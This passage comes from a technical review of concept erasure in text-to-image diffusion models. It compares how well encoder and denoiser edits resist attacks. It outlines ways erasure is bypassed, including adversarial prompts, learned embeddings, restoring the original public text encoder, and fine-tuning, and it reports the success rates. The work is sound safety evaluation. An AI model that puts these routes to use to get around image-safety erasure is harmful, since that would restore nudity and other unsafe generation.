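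LlavaGuard may be too lenient. Lee and colleagues also tested the unedited FLUX.1-dev on MMA and found nudity in 25.40% of the pictures, between Farashah and colleagues' two figures. Both teams used the same NudeNet threshold for these prompts, so the threshold can't explain the gap between 25.40% and 67.90%. The flagged midriffs and shoulders suggest that Farashah and colleagues counted more body parts as nudity than Lee and colleagues did. Different generation settings could also contribute.

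We also can't tell whether HiRM or TEA transfers better to FLUX.1-dev, because HiRM's 37.89% and TEA's 48.10% come from different Ring-A-Bell prompts and different ways of counting. TEA should transfer better in principle, because it also replaces T5.

Farashah and colleagues report neither FID nor CLIP scores for the transferred encoders, only sample pictures in which the scenes remain recognizable. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the same training had lowered the CLIP score by about one point out of 32. None of the three teams ran TIFA after a transfer, so they could have missed losses in counting or colour like those Yousaf and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

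### Models that use a language model as the encoder

Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo need erased encoders of their own, but Poppi and colleagues found that part of the work can carry over even between different encoders. They started with 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts and a separate language model, such as Llama 3.1. With a(p) for the average of the model's final token vectors for prompt p, they computed a safety direction:

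v = (1/N) Σᵢ [ a(safe promptᵢ) − a(unsafe promptᵢ) ].

They then ran 27,000 harmless texts through this model and the image generator's encoder and fitted a simple map T from one set of vectors to the other. During generation, they add α · T(v), rescaled to suit the target, to every token vector of the prompt, where the constant α sets the strength. Finding the direction doesn't require running unsafe prompts through the image generator's encoder.

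The next table gives the share of I2P prompts that produced unsafe pictures, counting nudity and other disturbing content, with Llama 3.1 as the source.

| Direction added | Qwen-Image: unsafe | CLIP score | FID | Z-Image-Turbo: unsafe | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 0.332 | 31.5 | 30.4% | 0.319 | 31.7 |
| Random | 22.2% | 0.279 | 42.1 | 17.1% | 0.274 | 45.8 |
| Computed in the target encoder | 16.3% | 0.318 | 34.6 | 9.1% | 0.288 | 42.1 |
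| Transferred, linear map | 17.1% | 0.319 | 33.9 | 10.5% | 0.287 | 42.2 |
| Transferred, orthogonal map | 8.7% | 0.297 | 43.1 | 0.2% | 0.249 | 73.5 |

A direction transferred with a linear map does almost as well as one computed from unsafe prompts in the target encoder. The 0.2% for Z-Image-Turbo is misleading because the pictures had deteriorated badly by then. Even a random direction removes over 40% of the unsafe pictures in both models, so some of the apparent safety comes from disturbing the embeddings in any direction. But the random direction harms prompt matching more than the linear map does and leaves more unsafe pictures.

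This method steers generation and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. A developer who wanted an erased encoder for Qwen-Image would still have to retrain Qwen2.5-VL, and could reuse the result only in other generators built on Qwen2.5-VL.

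## What the untouched denoiser can still produce

The frozen denoiser can still generate the concept from any embedding that used to produce it, so the erasure works only if every input passes through the fine-tuned text encoder. Many generators also accept a picture to edit or extend, which reaches the denoiser without passing through that encoder. The encoder still affects the result through the prompt, but it can't remove the picture's influence.

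### Who controls the encoder

Users of a hosted service can't replace any part of the model, because it runs on the operator's computers. If the service accepts only text, every request passes through the erased encoder, and the ASR on text prompts is a fair measure of the risk. Lee and colleagues write in their ethics statement that they intend HiRM for deployments that a provider or platform controls.

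A user who downloads the model's weights can replace the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a CLIP encoder that OpenAI published, so a user can restore the original encoder and recover the unedited model. In Farashah and colleagues' tests, this would raise the average attack success rate from 1.14% with TEA back to 92.58%.

If the original model is already public, erasing the concept from the denoiser offers little more protection than erasing it from the text encoder, because users can download the original denoiser too. With a new model, a developer can edit the denoiser before release and never publish the original, so users have to retrain the model to recover what it lost. That protection is missing if the developer edits only a text encoder that was already public, because users can download the original encoder. A private encoder would avoid this problem, but most of the generators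 discussed here use public ones.

### Learned embeddings

Even with the erased encoder in place, inputs other than ordinary text can make the model produce the erased concept. Zhang and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn with learned embeddings, the kind of input vector that textual inversion fits to example pictures. The table compares these embeddings with UnlearnDiffAtk, the strongest of the three text attacks in the same test.

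| Erased concept | ASR, strongest text attack | ASR, learned embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21.13% | 39.44% |
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 28% |
| Church | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 14% | 48% |
| Tench | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 44% |

The rate for nudity roughly doubles, while the rate for Van Gogh's style rises fourteenfold. A learned embedding doesn't rely on the painter's name, so AdvUnlearn loses much of the advantage it had in erasing his style compared with nudity.

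Learned embeddings enter the encoder at the same point as ordinary token vectors and then pass through all of its retrained blocks. This is probably why more than half of the attempts still fail. The rates in the table therefore measure how well the encoder stops unusual inputs, and understate what the denoiser can produce.

Zhang and colleagues point out that learned embeddings can also represent objects that a model never saw in training, so recovering a concept doesn't prove that the model had kept it. With an encoder method, the model certainly kept it, because the denoiser's weights haven't changed. The caveat matters more for methods that edit the denoiser, where a recovered church could come from knowledge that survived the edit or from the new embedding.

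Some of those methods are vulnerable too. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, found that both learned embeddings and UnlearnDiffAtk readily recovered concepts after erasure with UCE or a version of ESD. Three other methods resisted both attacks: STEREO, gradient ascent (which raises the training loss, as few-shot unlearning does) and TaskVec (which first strengthens the concept, then moves the weights in the opposite direction). Zhang and colleagues tested learned embeddings only against AdvUnlearn, so their test can't show whether encoder methods are more vulnerable than denoiser methods.

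### Two probes of HiRM

Lee and colleagues also ran two tests from Lu and colleagues on HiRM-S. Diffusion completion checks whether an erased model will finish a picture of the concept that the original model began. Noise-based probing checks whether extra randomness during generation brings the concept back. The tests covered ten objects and three artists' styles, but not nudity.

An image classifier then checked the images for the erased objects. In the table, lower is better for the two probes, and higher is better for unrelated concepts.

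| Method | Part edited | Diffusion completion | Noise-based probing | Accuracy on unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | denoiser | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD (one version) | denoiser | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | denoiser | 36.5% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| TaskVec | denoiser | 2.4% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | denoiser | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | denoiser | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
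| HiRM-S | encoder | 9.4% | 7.0% | 81.1% |

HiRM-S resists both probes much better than UCE, ESD and RECE do, even though it removed none of the denoiser's knowledge. In both tests, the prompt presumably still passes through the erased encoder, which steers the remaining steps away from the concept even if the picture has started to show it. A low score on these probes therefore doesn't prove that a model can no longer draw a concept.

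The three methods that best resist diffusion completion also do the most damage to other concepts. HiRM-S has the highest accuracy on those other concepts, and preserving them is the main attraction of blocking access to a concept instead of trying to destroy it. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, however, because Lee and colleagues ran only HiRM-S themselves and took the other methods' results from Lu and colleagues.

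Lu and colleagues also used an inpainting test, in which the model fills in a masked part of a picture from its surroundings. Lee and colleagues don't report this test for HiRM. It would probably be harder for an encoder method, because the denoiser can infer the missing object directly from the surroundings.

### Fine-tuning after erasure

Fine-tuning the denoiser changes how it responds to embeddings, so an embedding that was safe when the developer trained the encoder may no longer be safe. Someone can cause this deliberately by retraining an erased model on examples of the concept, which researchers call relearning. Farashah and colleagues didn't test TEA against relearning. They assume attackers can read the model's weights but not change them, and they leave resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

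It can also happen by accident. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) consider a provider who fine-tunes a safe model on harmless pictures to suit a customer. Their benchmark covers eleven erasure methods, including AdvUnlearn but not Safe-CLIP, DES, HiRM or TEA. They don't specify whether their version of AdvUnlearn trained the encoder or the denoiser, so even the AdvUnlearn result may not involve an erased encoder.

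The benchmark measures how much harmful output changes after fine-tuning. If Δ is the change in the harmfulness rate, the robustness score is

R = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ)).

A score of 0.5 means no change, and a lower score means the model became more harmful. The table gives the scores after three kinds of fine-tuning on about 5,000 captioned COCO pictures.

| Method | All denoiser weights | Cross-attention only | Low-rank adapters |
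|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.087 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.950 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.819 |
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 |

AdvUnlearn has the lowest or second-lowest score of the eleven methods in every column. Low-rank adapters, the lightest kind of fine-tuning, did less harm to most methods than the other kinds did, but more harm to AdvUnlearn.

The size of the effect is harder to judge. The harmfulness rate must be in percent, because a rate between 0 and 1 couldn't produce a score as high as 0.980. AdvUnlearn's scores of 0.159 and 0.087 then correspond to rises of only about 1.7 and 2.4 percentage points. Alam and colleagues describe AdvUnlearn's result as a severe collapse, which doesn't fit such small changes. Either the formula isn't quite what they computed or the description is too strong, so the ranking is more informative than the scores.

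They also may not have tested the encoder that Zhang and colleagues released. Fine-tuning lowered AdvUnlearn's FID by 57 points, so the score must have started at 57 or higher, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 19.34 for their nudity encoder. A smaller set of test pictures could explain part of the difference. A provider might miss the problem because the pictures got better while the model became less safe.

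Alam and colleagues argue that methods which leave the cross-attention layers unchanged, as every encoder method does, remain vulnerable when someone fine-tunes those layers. Cross-attention determines how the denoiser responds to each embedding, so even harmless fine-tuning could strengthen its response to traces of the concept that remain in the edited encoder's output. This is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't test it directly.

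Repeating the erasure after fine-tuning may help. In a small test, this recovered 86% of the original safety level for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for Forget-Me-Not, another denoiser method. Encoder methods might benefit less. DES, HiRM and TEA never run the denoiser during training, so repeating them with the same settings would produce much the same encoder as before, however much the denoiser had changed. AdvUnlearn could adapt to the changed denoiser because its loss depends on the denoiser's output. If the fine-tuning had changed only the encoder, the provider could reload the erased encoder.

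### Erasing the concept in both places

A developer who can't rely on the edited encoder staying in place can also erase the concept from the denoiser. In FLUX.1-dev, adding HiRM's encoder to ESD lowered the attack success rate on the shortest Ring-A-Bell prompts from 41.05% to 12.63%. Adding it to EraseAnything lowered the rate from 29.47% to 3.16%. There was almost no change in CLIP score.

These low rates also depend on the erased encoder. If a user restored the original encoder, only the denoiser edit would protect the model, and the ASR would rise to the rate for that edit alone, which is still far below the unedited model's 88.42%. Of the denoiser edits in this test, Kumari and colleagues' method has the lowest ASR on its own, at 11.58%.

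Editing the denoiser as well has drawbacks that the CLIP score hardly reflects. In Lee and colleagues' sample pictures from FLUX.1-dev, the three denoiser methods often changed the composition and background, while HiRM mostly kept them. A combined defence is also harder to reuse, because loading the erased encoder into another model doesn't transfer the denoiser edit.

When Lee and colleagues combined HiRM with SPEED, each edit had a different target: 50 celebrities for SPEED and nudity for HiRM-S.

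| Measure | SPEED alone | HiRM-S alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of erased celebrities | 3.46% | – | 3.64% |
| Recognition of retained celebrities | 88.48% | – | 79.30% |
| Nudity, MMA | – | 3.30% | 1.70% |
| Nudity, I2P | – | 0.66% | 0.43% |
| CLIP score | – | 0.306 | 0.304 |

Both erasures still work in the combined model, though it renders the retained celebrities less well. Neither edit can substitute for the other. If someone restored the original encoder, the celebrities would remain erased, but SPEED's edit was not meant to stop the denoiser from drawing nudity.
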